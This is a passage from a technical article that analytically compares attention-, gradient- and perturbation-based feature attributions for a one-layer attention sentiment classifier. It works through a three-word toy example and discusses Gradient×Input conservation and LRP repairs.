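# Gradient-based and perturbation-based explanations of simple attention networks: an analytical comparison

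## What is being explained, and why use such a small network?

Feature attribution is a branch of explainable AI, the study of how to make the outputs of machine learning models understandable to people. An attribution method takes a trained model and one input, and gives each part of the input a number meant to measure how much it contributed to the output. For a model that classifies film reviews as favourable or unfavourable, the parts are usually words. Most attribution methods are post-hoc, meaning that they analyse a model after training and do not change it.

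There are many such methods, and they disagree, sometimes badly. In *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024) ran seven of them on a small sentiment classifier, using one short sentence that described attention-based explanations as popular but questionable. All seven gave "questionable" a large score, but only two showed that it lowered the classifier's output, and two others ranked "popular" highest. The network, sentence and output were the same each time, so the disagreement must come from the methods. The classifier is small enough that we can write exact or nearly exact formulas for what several of these methods compute and see where the formulas differ.

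### How the network turns a review into a number

A trained network is a function with many parameters, which are numbers that a training procedure has tuned on labelled examples. This one takes the text of a review and returns a single number f. If f is above zero, the review counts as positive.

The text first has to become numbers. *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) defines a token as the atomic unit of text for a model, usually a fragment chosen by frequency, so that common words stay whole and rare ones break into pieces. Lopardo and colleagues assume for simplicity that each token is a word, so the two terms are interchangeable from here on. Each token has an embedding, a list of numbers learned in training (128 in this network). The network adds a second list that depends only on the word's position t in the text, and the sum is the vector e_t. Phuong and Hutter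 (2022) point out in *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* that without the positional part, a model of this type treats a text as a bag of words, so shuffling the words changes nothing.

Next comes attention. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, describe it as a weighted sum at heart, with complications in how the weights arise and in what gets summed. The weights come from two vectors called the query and the key. What gets summed is a third vector, the value. The network obtains keys and values by multiplying each embedding by a matrix of parameters:

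k_t = W_k e_t and v_t = W_v e_t

The query q comes from a matrix W_q in the same way. In a full transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, every token has its own query, which produces a table of weights from each token to every other token. A classifier needs only one row of that table, by convention the row for a special classification token that is placed at the start of every text and has no meaning of its own.

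The dot product of the query with a word's key, divided by a constant, gives the word's score:

s_t = q · k_t / √d_att

Here d_att is the length of the query and key vectors, 64 in this case. The division keeps the scores moderate, since exponentials of large numbers cause numerical trouble in training. A function called the softmax then turns scores into shares. It exponentiates each score, g_t = exp(s_t), and divides by the total:

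α_t = g_t / (sum of all g)

The attention weights α_t are positive and sum to 1. They depend only on the differences between scores, because adding the same constant to every score multiplies every g by the same factor, which cancels.

The network uses the weights to average the value vectors, and a final linear layer, here a single row of parameters W_ℓ, turns the averaged vector into one number. This whole unit, with its own query, key and value matrices, is an attention head. Lopardo and colleagues run K heads side by side and average their outputs:

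f = (1/K) Σ_i W_ℓ Σ_t α_t v_t

with a separate W_ℓ, α_t and v_t for each head i. Textbook transformers join the heads' vectors end to end and apply one large matrix. The average does the same job, since one can cut a long row of parameters into K pieces and absorb the factor 1/K into them.

Padding affects the network's output. The network has T_max = 256 positions, and when a review is shorter than that, filler tokens take up the rest. Each filler token has the same embedding h plus the positional vector of its place. The sum in the denominator of the attention weights runs over all 256 positions, so the filler receives attention and its value vectors enter the average. The general attention algorithm of Phuong and Hutter includes a mask that can set chosen scores to minus infinity, which makes their weights zero. The equation of Lopardo and colleagues has no such mask for padding.

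One head has 24,640 parameters (three matrices of 64 by 128, and a row of 64), leaving aside the additive constants that the analysis sets to zero. The six heads in the paper's illustrations have just under 148,000 in total, and the embedding table adds more. Lopardo and colleagues trained the network on 20,000 film reviews from the IMDB collection and kept 25,000 for testing.

The network studied here leaves out much of a working language model. It has one attention layer and the final linear layer, and the softmax is its only non-linearity. Jurafsky and Martin give the usual depth of a working model as 12 to 96 or more stacked blocks. Each block contains attention and a small feedforward network, which applies a non-linear function to each token's vector. Skip connections add a component's input to its output, and layer normalization (LayerNorm) rescales each vector to a standard mean and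 spread.

### One head computes a weighted average

With a single head the formula gets simpler. The output layer is linear, so it can move inside the sum:

f = W_ℓ Σ_t α_t v_t = Σ_t α_t (W_ℓ v_t) = Σ_t α_t u_t

The number u_t = W_ℓ v_t is the word's output value. It is what the network would return if all the attention fell on that word. A value vector has 64 components, but only this one combination of them ever reaches the output. So f is a weighted average of the output values, with the attention weights as the weights. Writing the weights out gives a form that is often handier:

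f = (sum of all g_t u_t) / (sum of all g_t)

The output therefore always lies between the smallest and largest u_t. With no positions and no padding, a review consisting of "superb" ten times gets exactly the same f as "superb" once, whereas a model that added up word scores would give it ten times as much.

The more important consequence is that words affect one another only through the denominator, where a larger g for one word means a smaller share for all the others. In a one-layer network, the classification token's query is the same for every review because nothing alters that token before the query forms. A word's score and output value therefore depend only on the word and its position. If "not" comes before "good", the output value of "good" doesn't change. This severely limits the network's ability to process English, but it makes the algebra much simpler because each word enters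 the output through just two numbers.

With several heads, f is an average of K weighted averages, which cannot in general be reduced to a single weighted average. Suppose two heads process two words. The first head has attention weights 0.9 and 0.1 and output values 2 and −2. The second has weights 0.1 and 0.9 and output values −2 and 2. Each head returns 1.6, so f = 1.6. But averaging over the heads gives weights of 0.5 and 0.5 and output values of 0 and 0, which combine to give 0. Averaging attention over the heads before interpreting it therefore loses information, which is a reason to work with one head first.

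### The three-word example

The rest of the comparison uses one toy network and one review, "good, slow, superb". There is a single head, with no positions and no padding. Each word's embedding consists of two numbers, its score and its output value (s_t, u_t):

| Word | Score s | g = exp(s) | Attention weight α | Output value u | α × u |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | ln 5 | 5 | 0.5 | 2 | 1.0 |
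| slow | ln 2 | 2 | 0.2 | −1 | −0.2 |
| superb | ln 3 | 3 | 0.3 | 4 | 1.2 |
| Total | | 10 | 1 | | f = 2 |

This is a very small instance of the model above. The queries and keys are one number long, the query is fixed at 1, W_k picks out the first number of the embedding, W_v picks out the second, and W_ℓ is 1. Each word therefore has score s_t and output value u_t. The classification token only supplies the query, so the average is over the three words. The logarithms make the exponentials whole numbers.

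The g values are 5, 2 and 3, which sum to 10, so the attention weights are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. The output is 0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × (−1) + 0.3 × 4 = 1 − 0.2 + 1.2 = 2. The review is positive. "Good" has the largest attention weight, but "superb" supplies the largest term in the sum, so one could defend either as the word that mattered most.

The example also includes a placeholder, the token that some methods substitute for a removed word. Its embedding is (0, 0), so its output value is zero, but its score of zero gives g = exp(0) = 1, and it still takes a share of the attention. Padding the three-word review to 256 positions with 253 filler tokens that have this embedding would raise the total of the g_t from 10 to 263. The sum of the g_t u_t would remain 20, so f would drop from 2 to about 0.08. The example leaves padding out to avoid this effect, though the calculation does not predict what happens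 in practice, because a trained network would have learned parameters that cope with its own padding.

### When the output does not depend on attention

Suppose every word in a one-head network has the same output value c. Then

f = Σ_t α_t c = c Σ_t α_t = c

because the weights sum to 1. The attention weights have dropped out altogether. They may be equal, or one word may have nearly all of the attention, and f is c regardless.

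If all three output values in the example are 2, raising the score of "slow" from ln 2 to ln 92 changes the values of g to 5, 92 and 3, and the weights to 0.05, 0.92 and 0.03. "Slow" goes from having the smallest weight to having almost all of it, but f is still 2. With the original output values of 2, −1 and 4, the same change in score makes the output (10 − 92 + 12) / 100 = −0.7, and the review's classification flips from positive to negative. The attention weights are the same in both networks, so nobody could tell from the weights alone whether the shift in attention changed the decision.

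If a share m of the attention moves from some words to others, f changes by at most m times the gap between the largest and smallest output values. In the example, a share of 0.72 moved and the gap is 5, so f could have changed by at most 3.6. It changed by 2.7. When all the output values are equal, the gap is zero, so moving attention cannot change f.

In the full model with several heads, this requires the output values to be equal within each head, though they may differ between heads. If the input is padded, the filler tokens must also have the same output value as the words, because the average includes them.

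A similar observation appears in the literature on large models. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) summarises the criticism that quite different attention distributions can lead to identical or nearly identical predictions, so the attention cannot be determined from the output. Researchers have disputed since 2019 whether this disqualifies attention as an explanation. The simplest case is when the output values are equal, where the result can be proved in one line.

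### Why a formula helps

The methods compared fall into three families. Attention-based explanations report each word's attention weight, either averaged over the heads or taken as the largest across them. Gradient-based explanations measure how fast f changes when a word's embedding moves slightly, and reduce the resulting vector of slopes to one number. Perturbation-based explanations remove words from the text and record how f changes. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), for example, removes random sets of words and fits a linear model to the resulting values of f.

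Researchers would usually decide among competing methods with a benchmark, but explanations have no ground truth to check against, as *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) notes, whereas a classifier's predictions can be checked against labels. Researchers instead use evaluation metrics. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) cites a review that counted more than 400 of them, in 41 families, and several follow-up studies that found many of the popular ones unreliable. It adds that contradictory explanations can get similar scores for fidelity, the property that most of this evaluation relies on. *Explainability Research Must Focus on Foundations rather than Ad hoc Methods* (Srinivas, 2026) argues that after thousands of papers the field has not settled on a single definition of its basic ideas,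 let alone a standard test.

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues respond by building artificial data from which they can remove a component cleanly. They treat the resulting change in the model's output, f with the component minus f without it, as the component's true importance. This is sensible and ties the standard to the model's actual behaviour. But it also settles by definition a question at issue here, because if importance is the effect of removal, methods that remove components start with an advantage over methods that compute slopes.

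A formula avoids the need for such a benchmark. A three-word review has only eight subsets, so a reader can calculate the network's output on every one by hand. The reader can also work out exactly what happens when a score rises or an output value changes sign, with no sampling noise and no doubt about whether the test data were representative. The number each method gives each word can then be compared with what the network really does. If a method gives weight to something that has no effect on f, the comparison reveals the error and the formula shows which term is responsible.

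Mardaoui and Garreau (2021), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, argued for starting with simple models. They reasoned that if a model's decision depends on the presence of a particular word, an explanation should give that word a high weight, and that a method without even this guarantee is risky to use on a model with billions of parameters. They proved that LIME gives meaningful explanations for linear models and simple decision trees. An attention layer is neither of these, because of the softmax, so it needs its own analysis.

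In *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) started from extremely simple functions, which equal 1 inside a box and 0 outside it, on the grounds that here at least one can be confident of the explanation. They then built up to formulas for deep networks. Their first definition gives each input feature a 1 if it lies within its side of the box. They replaced this with a version that multiplies by the length of the other side, so that a feature under a tight condition counts for more than one under a loose condition. Even for these simple functions, both definitions are reasonable, and they give different numbers.

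The same reservation applies to the three-word example. We can calculate exactly what f would be without "slow", or how steeply f rises with the score of "superb", but the calculation doesn't settle which of these quantities people want when they ask how much a word mattered. A small network does let us check whether methods disagree because they correctly measure different quantities or because at least one measures its intended quantity incorrectly.

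These results may not carry over to large models. Lopardo and colleagues used one layer because it performed well on the film reviews and was already hard enough to analyse, and they left out skip connections because adding them had not improved performance. They also concede that approximation errors could accumulate from layer to layer in a deeper network. Still, if a method that is supposed to work on any model misdescribes a one-layer network with a three-word input, that is a counterexample to the general claim, however the method performs on deeper networks. Success on the small network would support the method only for networks in which words interact solely through a shared denominator, which excludes models with dozens of layers.

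## What does the gradient of an attention layer contain?

The word "slow" can't be changed by a small amount, so gradient-based methods take slopes with respect to its embedding e_t. In the network of Lopardo and colleagues, each word's embedding has 128 numbers, so each word has 128 slopes, which together form its gradient.

Theorem 4.1 of their paper gives those slopes in terms of the network's parameters. The derivation is short because a word's embedding affects the output only through two numbers, its score s_t and its output value u_t. We can therefore find the slope of f with respect to each number, then use the chain rule to get the slope with respect to the embedding.

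### Differentiating the softmax and the weighted sum

Write G for the sum of all the g, so that α_t = g_t / G. Since g_t = exp(s_t), its derivative with respect to s_t is g_t again. Raising s_t therefore increases both the numerator and the total, and the quotient rule gives

∂α_t/∂s_t = (g_t G − g_t²) / G² = α_t (1 − α_t)

For any other word r, the numerator stays the same and only the total grows:

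∂α_r/∂s_t = −g_r g_t / G² = −α_r α_t

The other words together lose exactly what word t gains, as they must if the weights are to go on summing to 1.

The output is f = Σ_r α_r u_r. Putting in the two derivatives gives

∂f/∂s_t = α_t (1 − α_t) u_t − α_t Σ_{r≠t} α_r u_r = α_t (u_t − Σ_r α_r u_r) = α_t (u_t − f)

The sum now includes the term −α_t² u_t, so it covers all the words and is equal to f. Similarly, giving one exam more weight raises a student's average only if the mark on that exam was above the average.

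The slope for the output value needs no work, since u_t appears once in the sum, multiplied by α_t. So ∂f/∂u_t = α_t.

It remains to get back to the embedding. Both u_t = W_ℓ W_v e_t and s_t = q · (W_k e_t) / √d_att are linear in e_t, so their gradients are fixed vectors, W_vᵀ W_ℓᵀ and W_kᵀ q / √d_att. (The raised T swaps a matrix's rows and columns.) Multiplying each by its slope and adding gives the theorem for one head:

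gradient of f with respect to e_t = α_t W_vᵀ W_ℓᵀ + (α_t / √d_att) (u_t − f) W_kᵀ q

With several heads, one averages this expression over the heads. The paper's printed proof has a wrong index and omits a value vector, but its final formula is correct. Lopardo and colleagues checked the formula numerically.

In the three-word example the embedding is the pair (s_t, u_t), so the gradient is simply the pair of slopes (α_t (u_t − f), α_t):

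- good: (0.5 × (2 − 2), 0.5) = (0, 0.5)
- slow: (0.2 × (−1 − 2), 0.2) = (−0.6, 0.2)
- superb: (0.3 × (4 − 2), 0.3) = (0.6, 0.3)

A hand calculation confirms the −0.6. Raising g for "slow" from 2 to 2.02 raises its score by 0.00995 and lowers f from 2 to 19.98 / 10.02, or about 1.994. The change in f divided by the change in score is −0.602. For larger changes, the slope gives only a rough estimate. Raising g to 92, as in the earlier example, adds 3.83 to the score, which corresponds to a fall of 2.3 in f at a slope of −0.6, but the actual fall was 2.7.

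### The value route and the score route

The two terms of the gradient correspond to two ways a word can affect the output. Changing the word's embedding changes its output value, which enters the average with weight α_t (the value route). It also changes the word's score, which shifts attention towards or away from the word (the score route). *AlphaToken* (Liu, Wu and Du, 2026) derives the same two terms for current language models under the names value-propagation and score-propagation.

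*Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (2026) describes attention weights as two-way routers along the value route, because the weight that multiplies a value on its way into the output also multiplies the gradient on its way back. For the score route, *DeltaTrace* (2026) points out that raising one word's weight lowers the weights of the others, and that the backward calculation accounts for this by subtracting a weighted average (f in the formula above).

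*DeltaTrace* also splits large changes between the two routes, but without using slopes. It multiplies each change in value by the average of the old and new weights, and each change in weight by the average of the old and new values. The two parts add up exactly to the change in f. Suppose a word with g = 12 and an output value of 1 replaces "slow" in the example. The weights become 0.25, 0.6 and 0.15, and f drops from 2 to 1.7. The value part is 0.4 × 2 = 0.8. The weight part is −0.25 × 2 + 0.4 × 0 − 0.15 × 4 = −1.1. The output drops even though the new word has a higher value than "slow", because it takes attention from two words whose values are higher than its own.

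The derivation holds the query q fixed. Boué (2025), in *Deep learning for pedestrians*, sets out the full backward pass of an attention head, with branches through the values, the keys and the queries. The query branch drops out here because q comes from the classification token, so no ordinary word's embedding affects it. The classification token is an exception if it also receives attention, as it does in the attention maps that Lopardo and colleagues print. Its embedding affects the query, so its gradient needs a further term, W_qᵀ Σ_r α_r (u_r − f) k_r / √d_att, which the theorem leaves out. In a network where ordinary words also supply queries, their gradients need a query term too, so *Context Staircase* (2026) divides the score route into a key part and a query part.

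Researchers disagree on whether an attribution should include the score route. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, deliberately excluded it to measure how much the output changes when a word changes slightly while the attention stays as the heatmap shows it. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka attribution*, compare RelP, which treats the attention weights as constants in the backward pass, with their variant RelP+QK, which lets the gradient pass through the scores.

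Liu and colleagues also drop the score term, but they do so to estimate, with little compute, which tokens are worth training on. They argue that the term is small because it has a factor of 1/√d_att and vanishes both when α_t is near 0 and when α_t is near 1, where f approaches u_t. They also compared attention weights with the distance between a token's value and the head's output, and found that both were large for few pairs of tokens.

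Neither a small α_t nor the factor 1/√d_att is a strong reason to ignore the score term. When α_t is near 0, the value term vanishes just as fast, so the score term is no smaller in comparison. The factor 1/√d_att shrinks the score term only if the query's length stays constant as d_att grows. If each component of the query keeps its size instead, the length grows like √d_att and cancels the factor. In the three-word example, where d_att is 1, the score slope is three times the value slope for "slow" and twice the value slope for "superb". Dropping the score term may be worthwhile in training, but an explanation that drops it omits a real effect on f.

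In slides from January 2025, Lopardo and colleagues make the opposite simplification, summarising the theorem as saying that a token contributes if α_t is not zero and its value deviates from the average. That describes only the score route. The output value of "good" equals f, but its gradient is still (0, 0.5). Giving "good" more attention doesn't change f. If g rises from 5 to 50, for example, f is still 110 / 55 = 2. But with g at 5, raising the output value of "good" by 0.1 raises f by 0.05.

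### From many slopes to one number per word

A reader who wants a heatmap needs one number per word, and the gradient has 128. With a single head this sounds worse than it is. The vectors W_vᵀ W_ℓᵀ and W_kᵀ q are the same for every word, so every word's gradient is a mixture of the same two vectors, and the two slopes α_t and α_t (u_t − f) contain everything specific to the word. Going from two numbers to one still loses something. Lopardo and colleagues consider four ways of doing it:

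- the mean of the gradient's components
- the L1 norm, which adds up their absolute values
- the L2 norm, which is the ordinary length of the vector
- Gradient×Input, the dot product of the gradient with the embedding

| Word | Attention weight | Gradient | Mean | L1 norm | L2 norm | Gradient×Input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | 0.5 | (0, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| slow | 0.2 | (−0.6, 0.2) | −0.20 | 0.8 | 0.63 | −0.62 |
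| superb | 0.3 | (0.6, 0.3) | 0.45 | 0.9 | 0.67 | 1.86 |

Both norms rank "good" last, though it has half the attention. They also give "slow" and "superb" almost the same score, because a norm is never negative. *Exploring the Role of BERT Token Representations to Explain Sentence Probing Results* (2021) makes the general point that absolute gradients show sensitivity but not the direction of the contribution. The L2 norm is the steepest rate at which f can rise when the embedding moves a short distance. For "slow", the steepest rise comes from moving towards less attention and a higher output value, so 0.63 measures how much could be gained by changing the word, not whether the word as written raised or lowered f.

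In the test sentence about attention-based explanations, only LIME and Gradient×Input gave "questionable" a negative score. The two norms could not have done so, because a norm is never negative.

The mean keeps a sign, but its sensible values in the table, with "slow" negative and "superb" highest, are luck. If the embedding stored −s_t in place of s_t and W_k multiplied it by −1, every review would get the same scores, weights and output, but the gradients would be (0, 0.5), (0.6, 0.2) and (−0.6, 0.3), with means of 0.25, 0.40 and −0.15. "Slow" would then look like the most favourable word in the review and "superb" like the only unfavourable one. The mean is proportional to the slope of f when all the embedding's numbers rise by the same amount, and that direction has no particular meaning in a learned embedding.

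This change of sign does not affect the norms, but a change of scale does. If the embedding stored 10 s_t instead of s_t and W_k were divided by 10, the network would again compute the same function, but the L2 norms would become 0.50, 0.21 and 0.31. These norms rank the tokens in the same order as the attention weights, whereas the original norms rank "good" last. Training settles on some scale, but it does not make steps of equal size in different coordinates comparable.

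Gradient×Input is immune to both changes, because a coordinate that becomes ten times larger has a slope ten times smaller. For one head it works out as

α_t u_t + α_t (u_t − f) s_t

where the first part comes from the value route and the second from the score route. For "slow" the parts are −0.2 and −0.42. (The three words' scores do not sum to the output of 2, which is a separate issue.) *ABLE* (2026), which compares language models by their token attributions, uses Gradient×Input as its default because it needs only one forward and one backward pass and because its formula is easy to analyse.

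The weakness of Gradient×Input is that it depends on the zero point. Arora and colleagues write the method as a slope multiplied by the difference between the actual input and a reference input. Plain Gradient×Input uses the zero vector as the reference, whether or not zero has any meaning in the network. Adding one placeholder with embedding (0, 0) to the review raises the sum of the g to 11 and lowers f by 0.18, to 20 / 11 (about 1.82). Yet the placeholder's Gradient×Input score is 0, as it would be for any token with that embedding. In the full network, e_t also includes the vector for the word's position, so part of each word's score comes from its position in the text.

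One can also report the score slope α_t (u_t − f) on its own, as *WISH* (Wahba, Iyengar and colleagues, 2026) does for models that describe images. It multiplies each image patch's attention weight by the difference between the patch's gradient and the weighted mean gradient, then uses the positive results to rank attention heads. In the one-layer network, the same calculation gives 0 for "good", −0.6 for "slow" and 0.6 for "superb". The signs for "slow" and "superb" are right, but the contribution of "good" is lost.

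### Is the gradient proportional to attention?

Lopardo and colleagues remark that the gradient is, to a first approximation, linear in α, and that this can partly explain why gradients correlate with attention weights. They add that the averaged attention correlates with the mean gradient and the L1 norm, but that the same does not hold for the maximum attention and the L2 norm.

This is partly right. The factor α_t multiplies both terms, so a word with no attention has no gradient. In a long review where most words get almost no attention, that alone could produce a fair correlation. But the rest of the gradient also varies from word to word, and in the three-word example this makes the correlation between the attention weights and the L2 norms negative (−0.85). Three words aren't evidence about typical reviews, but they do show that the formula doesn't guarantee a positive correlation.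 The formula also doesn't support the distinction between the norms. With one head, the L1 and L2 norms are each α_t times the corresponding norm of the same remaining vector, so neither is more linear in α_t than the other.

The word "linear" is itself only partly right, because f depends on the attention weights. Let m_t be the weighted average of the output values of all the words except t. Then f = α_t u_t + (1 − α_t) m_t, and the score slope becomes

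α_t (u_t − f) = α_t (1 − α_t) (u_t − m_t)

If the other words are unchanged, the size of this slope grows until α_t reaches 0.5 and then shrinks. For "slow", m_t is 22 / 8 = 2.75. The score slope is −0.6 at the word's attention weight of 0.2, but only −0.28 at a weight of 0.92, although the word then dominates the output. The linear approximation is good when attention is spread thinly and poor when one word has a large share. GIM, a method that Arora and colleagues include in their comparison, is based on the claim that this flattening, known as saturation, is a major reason why gradient attribution fails in language models. It softens the softmax in the backward pass.

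The factor u_t − f can also change sign when the word stays the same. If g for "superb" rises from 3 to 13, f becomes (10 − 2 + 52) / 20 = 3. "Good" still has a score of ln 5 and an output value of 2, but its score slope is now 0.25 × (2 − 3) = −0.25. More attention to "good" would now lower f, because the rest of the review is more positive than "good" is. The attention weight of "good" is still 0.25, so no function of that weight alone can reproduce the sign change.

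Lopardo and colleagues also consider words whose value is typical, meaning close to the weighted average, so that only α_t W_vᵀ W_ℓᵀ remains in the gradient. They note that a positive α_t can then give a negative explanation if the components of W_vᵀ W_ℓᵀ are negative, and they take this to reflect the true behaviour of the model. But that vector is the same for every word, so if its components have a negative mean, the mean gradient is negative for every typical word in every review, favourable or not. The final layer does enter the gradient, as they say, but finding the sign of a particular word's output value requires multiplying by the word's embedding, as Gradient×Input does.

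The experimental evidence for a correlation comes mostly from studies like Jain and Wallace's. They compared the ranking of words by attention with the ranking by gradient, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. Over seven text classification datasets, the average τ was between 0.65 and 0.81 for a simple model that processes each word separately before attention, and between 0.08 and 0.47 for a recurrent network, which first mixes information from the whole text into each word's vector. Their gradient score is the absolute value of Gradient×Input with the attention frozen. In the one-layer network this equals |α_t u_t|, so a strong correlation with α_t follows partly from the definition of the score, and these figures cannot be used to test a claim about the full gradient.

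The two rankings agree perfectly when every word has the same output value. The score slopes are then all zero, as *Mean Mode Screaming* (2026) proves for attention layers in general, but gradients along the value route can be nonzero. In the earlier variant of the example, where all three output values are 2, the gradients are (0, 0.5), (0, 0.2) and (0, 0.3). Their L2 norms equal the attention weights, even though shifting attention does not change f.

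## Do gradient attributions add up to the prediction?

In the three-word example, Gradient×Input gives "good" a score of 1.00 and the output is 2. We can interpret this as "good" supplying half of the output only if the scores of all the words sum to the output, a property called conservation (or completeness, or efficiency). For methods that compare the input with a baseline, the scores should sum to the difference between the outputs for the input and the baseline. A method without conservation may still rank the words well, but its scores are not amounts of the output, so a 1.00 in one review need not mean the same as a 1.00 in another.

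Gradient×Input fails the test here, because 1.00 − 0.62 + 1.86 = 2.24.

### Where the extra 0.24 comes from

Recall that for one head without additive constants, the Gradient×Input attribution of word t is

α_t u_t + α_t s_t (u_t − f)

The first terms sum to f, since that is how the network computes f. The second terms sum to

Σ α_t s_t (u_t − f) = Σ α_t s_t u_t − f Σ α_t s_t

The excess is the covariance of the scores and the output values, with the attention weights as probabilities. In the example, "good" adds nothing to it, "slow" adds −0.416 and "superb" adds 0.659, for a total of 0.243. The excess is positive when words with higher scores tend to have higher output values, and negative when they tend to have lower ones.

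The sum of the Gradient×Input scores is also the rate at which f changes when all the embeddings grow in proportion. If f were proportional to the embeddings, making them 1% larger would make f 1% larger, and the Gradient×Input scores would sum to f. In an attention head, larger embeddings increase the output values and also widen the gaps between the attention scores, which sharpens the attention. Making the three embeddings 1% larger raises f by about 0.0224, compared with 0.02 under proportional growth.

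With several heads, the excess is the average of the heads' covariances, so some heads get too much credit. In the two-head example from the first section, each head returns 1.6, but its Gradient×Input scores sum to 2.39. A head that divides its attention equally has no excess, because its attention scores are all the same.

### One network, many attributions

An excess of 12% might be tolerable. Gradient×Input has a worse defect, which the sum doesn't reveal.

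We can add to every embedding, including the placeholder's, a vector that changes each word's score by c but leaves its output value unchanged. In the toy network this vector is (c, 0). The full network has 128 dimensions, more than enough to choose a vector that also leaves the query unchanged. Because every score shifts by the same amount, the attention weights stay the same, and so does the output on every review. But the attribution of word t becomes α_t u_t + α_t (s_t + c)(u_t − f), a change of c α_t (u_t − f).

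| Word | c = 0 | c = −2 | c = −4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| slow | −0.62 | 0.58 | 1.78 |
| superb | 1.86 | 0.66 | −0.54 |
| Sum | 2.24 | 2.24 | 2.24 |

"Slow" gets a favourable attribution once c is below about −1.03, and "superb" gets an unfavourable one once c is below about −3.1. At c = −4 the explanation is close to the reverse of the truth, even though the network classifies every review exactly as before. The sum of the attributions is the same for every c, because the terms α_t (u_t − f) add up to zero.

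Training does not determine c either. The loss is the same for every c, so only a penalty on the size of the parameters could favour one value over another. This is the zero-point problem again, since a score of zero has no special role in a softmax.

### Holding the attention weights constant

Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, found the covariance excess in full transformers and proposed a repair. They used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a framework that Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015. LRP treats the output as the total "relevance" and passes it back through the network one layer at a time. Each type of layer has a rule for dividing relevance among its inputs. If every rule conserves the total, the relevance of the words sums to the output. Gradient×Input can be written as rules of this kind, one per layer type, so we can check separately whether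 each layer conserves relevance.

Their Proposition 3.1 concerns attention heads. Let the tokens x_i supply the keys and values, let the tokens x'_j supply the queries, and let y_j be the head's outputs. With R for relevance under Gradient×Input,

Σ R(x_i) + Σ R(x'_j) = Σ R(y_j) + 2 Σ_j Cov_j(s, x) · ∂f/∂y_j

where Cov_j is the covariance of scores and tokens under the attention weights of query j. The factor of 2 arises because the keys and the queries each contribute one covariance. In the one-layer network the words supply only keys, so their scores contain a single copy. If one also counts the classification token as an input, it receives the second copy and the total rises to 2.49.

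The proposition doesn't need its assumption that the scores and the tokens both average zero under the attention weights. The average of s times (x minus its mean) is the covariance whatever the means are, so the equation holds for any head without additive constants.

Proposition 3.2 deals with LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean from a set of numbers and divides by √(ε + Var). Here Var is their variance and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The share of relevance that survives the step is

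1 − Var / (ε + Var) = ε / (ε + Var)

With a variance of 1 and ε at the common setting of 10⁻⁶, about one millionth of the relevance is left. This is again because of how the output changes when the inputs grow in proportion. LayerNorm cancels almost any change of scale, so the rate of change is almost zero. For example, if ε is negligible, LayerNorm turns any two-number vector whose first number is larger into (1, −1). Small changes to the two numbers have no effect, so Gradient×Input gives both a score of zero, even if the whole prediction depends on which is larger. Longer vectors can have nonzero individual scores, but these nearly cancel.

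The fix is to treat the attention weights and LayerNorm's divisor as constants in the backward pass. This makes both layers linear, and Gradient×Input conserves relevance in linear layers without additive constants. In code, this means detaching the two quantities from the gradient calculation and then running Gradient×Input as usual, which takes slightly less time than running it without detaching them.

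The one-layer network has no LayerNorm, so only the attention rule applies. Holding α_t constant removes the second term of each attribution and leaves α_t u_t. The attributions are 1.0, −0.2 and 1.2, which sum to 2. They also don't change with c, because the scores now enter only through the attention weights.

These are the terms of the weighted average, and they omit the score route. Suppose the review gains a fourth word with an output value of 0 and a g of 10. The new word doubles the total of the g_t to 20 and halves f from 2 to 1, but its attribution is 0.5 × 0 = 0. The attributions of the other three words halve, although those words have not changed. Gradient×Input gives the new word −1.15, which has the right sign, but a shift of c = −2.3 would make that zero too.

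Conservation doesn't show which of these accounts is better, because giving each of the three words in the original review a score of 2/3 would also conserve the output without explaining anything.

### How much did the repair help?

Ali and colleagues tested the rules on transformers trained on several datasets, including the film reviews in IMDB and SST-2. They first checked conservation on SST-2 and on an image task built from handwritten digits. With both rules, the scores summed to nearly the model's output. Ali and colleagues attributed the small gaps to additive constants in the linear layers. With plain Gradient×Input on the digits, the sum was almost anticorrelated with the output.

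Their activation test then measured whether the attributions put the words in a useful order. The test replaces every token in a review with the placeholder UNK, then restores the original tokens one by one, from the highest attribution to the lowest, and records the model's probability for the correct class after each step. The score is the area under the curve of these probabilities, so a method does well if restoring its highest-ranked words quickly raises the probability of the correct class.

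| Order of restoring the words | IMDB | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.673 | 0.664 |
| Last-layer attention | 0.708 | 0.712 |
| Gradient×Input | 0.920 | 0.847 |
| Attention rule alone | 0.911 | 0.855 |
| LayerNorm rule alone | 0.935 | 0.907 |
| Both rules | 0.939 | 0.908 |

Attention weights from the last layer did little better than a random order. Gradient×Input did far better, even though its attributions don't add up to the prediction. Most of the further gain came from the LayerNorm rule. Using the attention and LayerNorm rules together added 0.019 to the Gradient×Input score on IMDB and 0.061 on SST-2, while the LayerNorm rule alone added 0.015 and 0.060. The attention rule alone made the IMDB result slightly worse.

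Results on the other datasets are similar. Across all nine, the attention rule alone did better than Gradient×Input on six, matched it on one and did worse on two, while the LayerNorm rule alone did better on every dataset. Adding the attention rule to the LayerNorm rule always helped, but by at most 0.015.

The attention rule did better on a second test, which replaces tokens with UNK in order of absolute attribution, smallest first, and measures how much the output changes. On SST-2, the error (lower is better) fell from 2.10 for Gradient×Input to 1.78 with the LayerNorm rule and 1.56 with both the LayerNorm and attention rules.

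These experiments therefore offer only modest support for the repair in a one-layer network without LayerNorm. They show that the full repair works in transformers, but the part that turns Gradient×Input into α_t u_t made the smaller difference in the activation test. Both tests also score a method by the effect of replacing words with a placeholder, which favours attributions that resemble that effect.

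### Sending relevance back through the softmax

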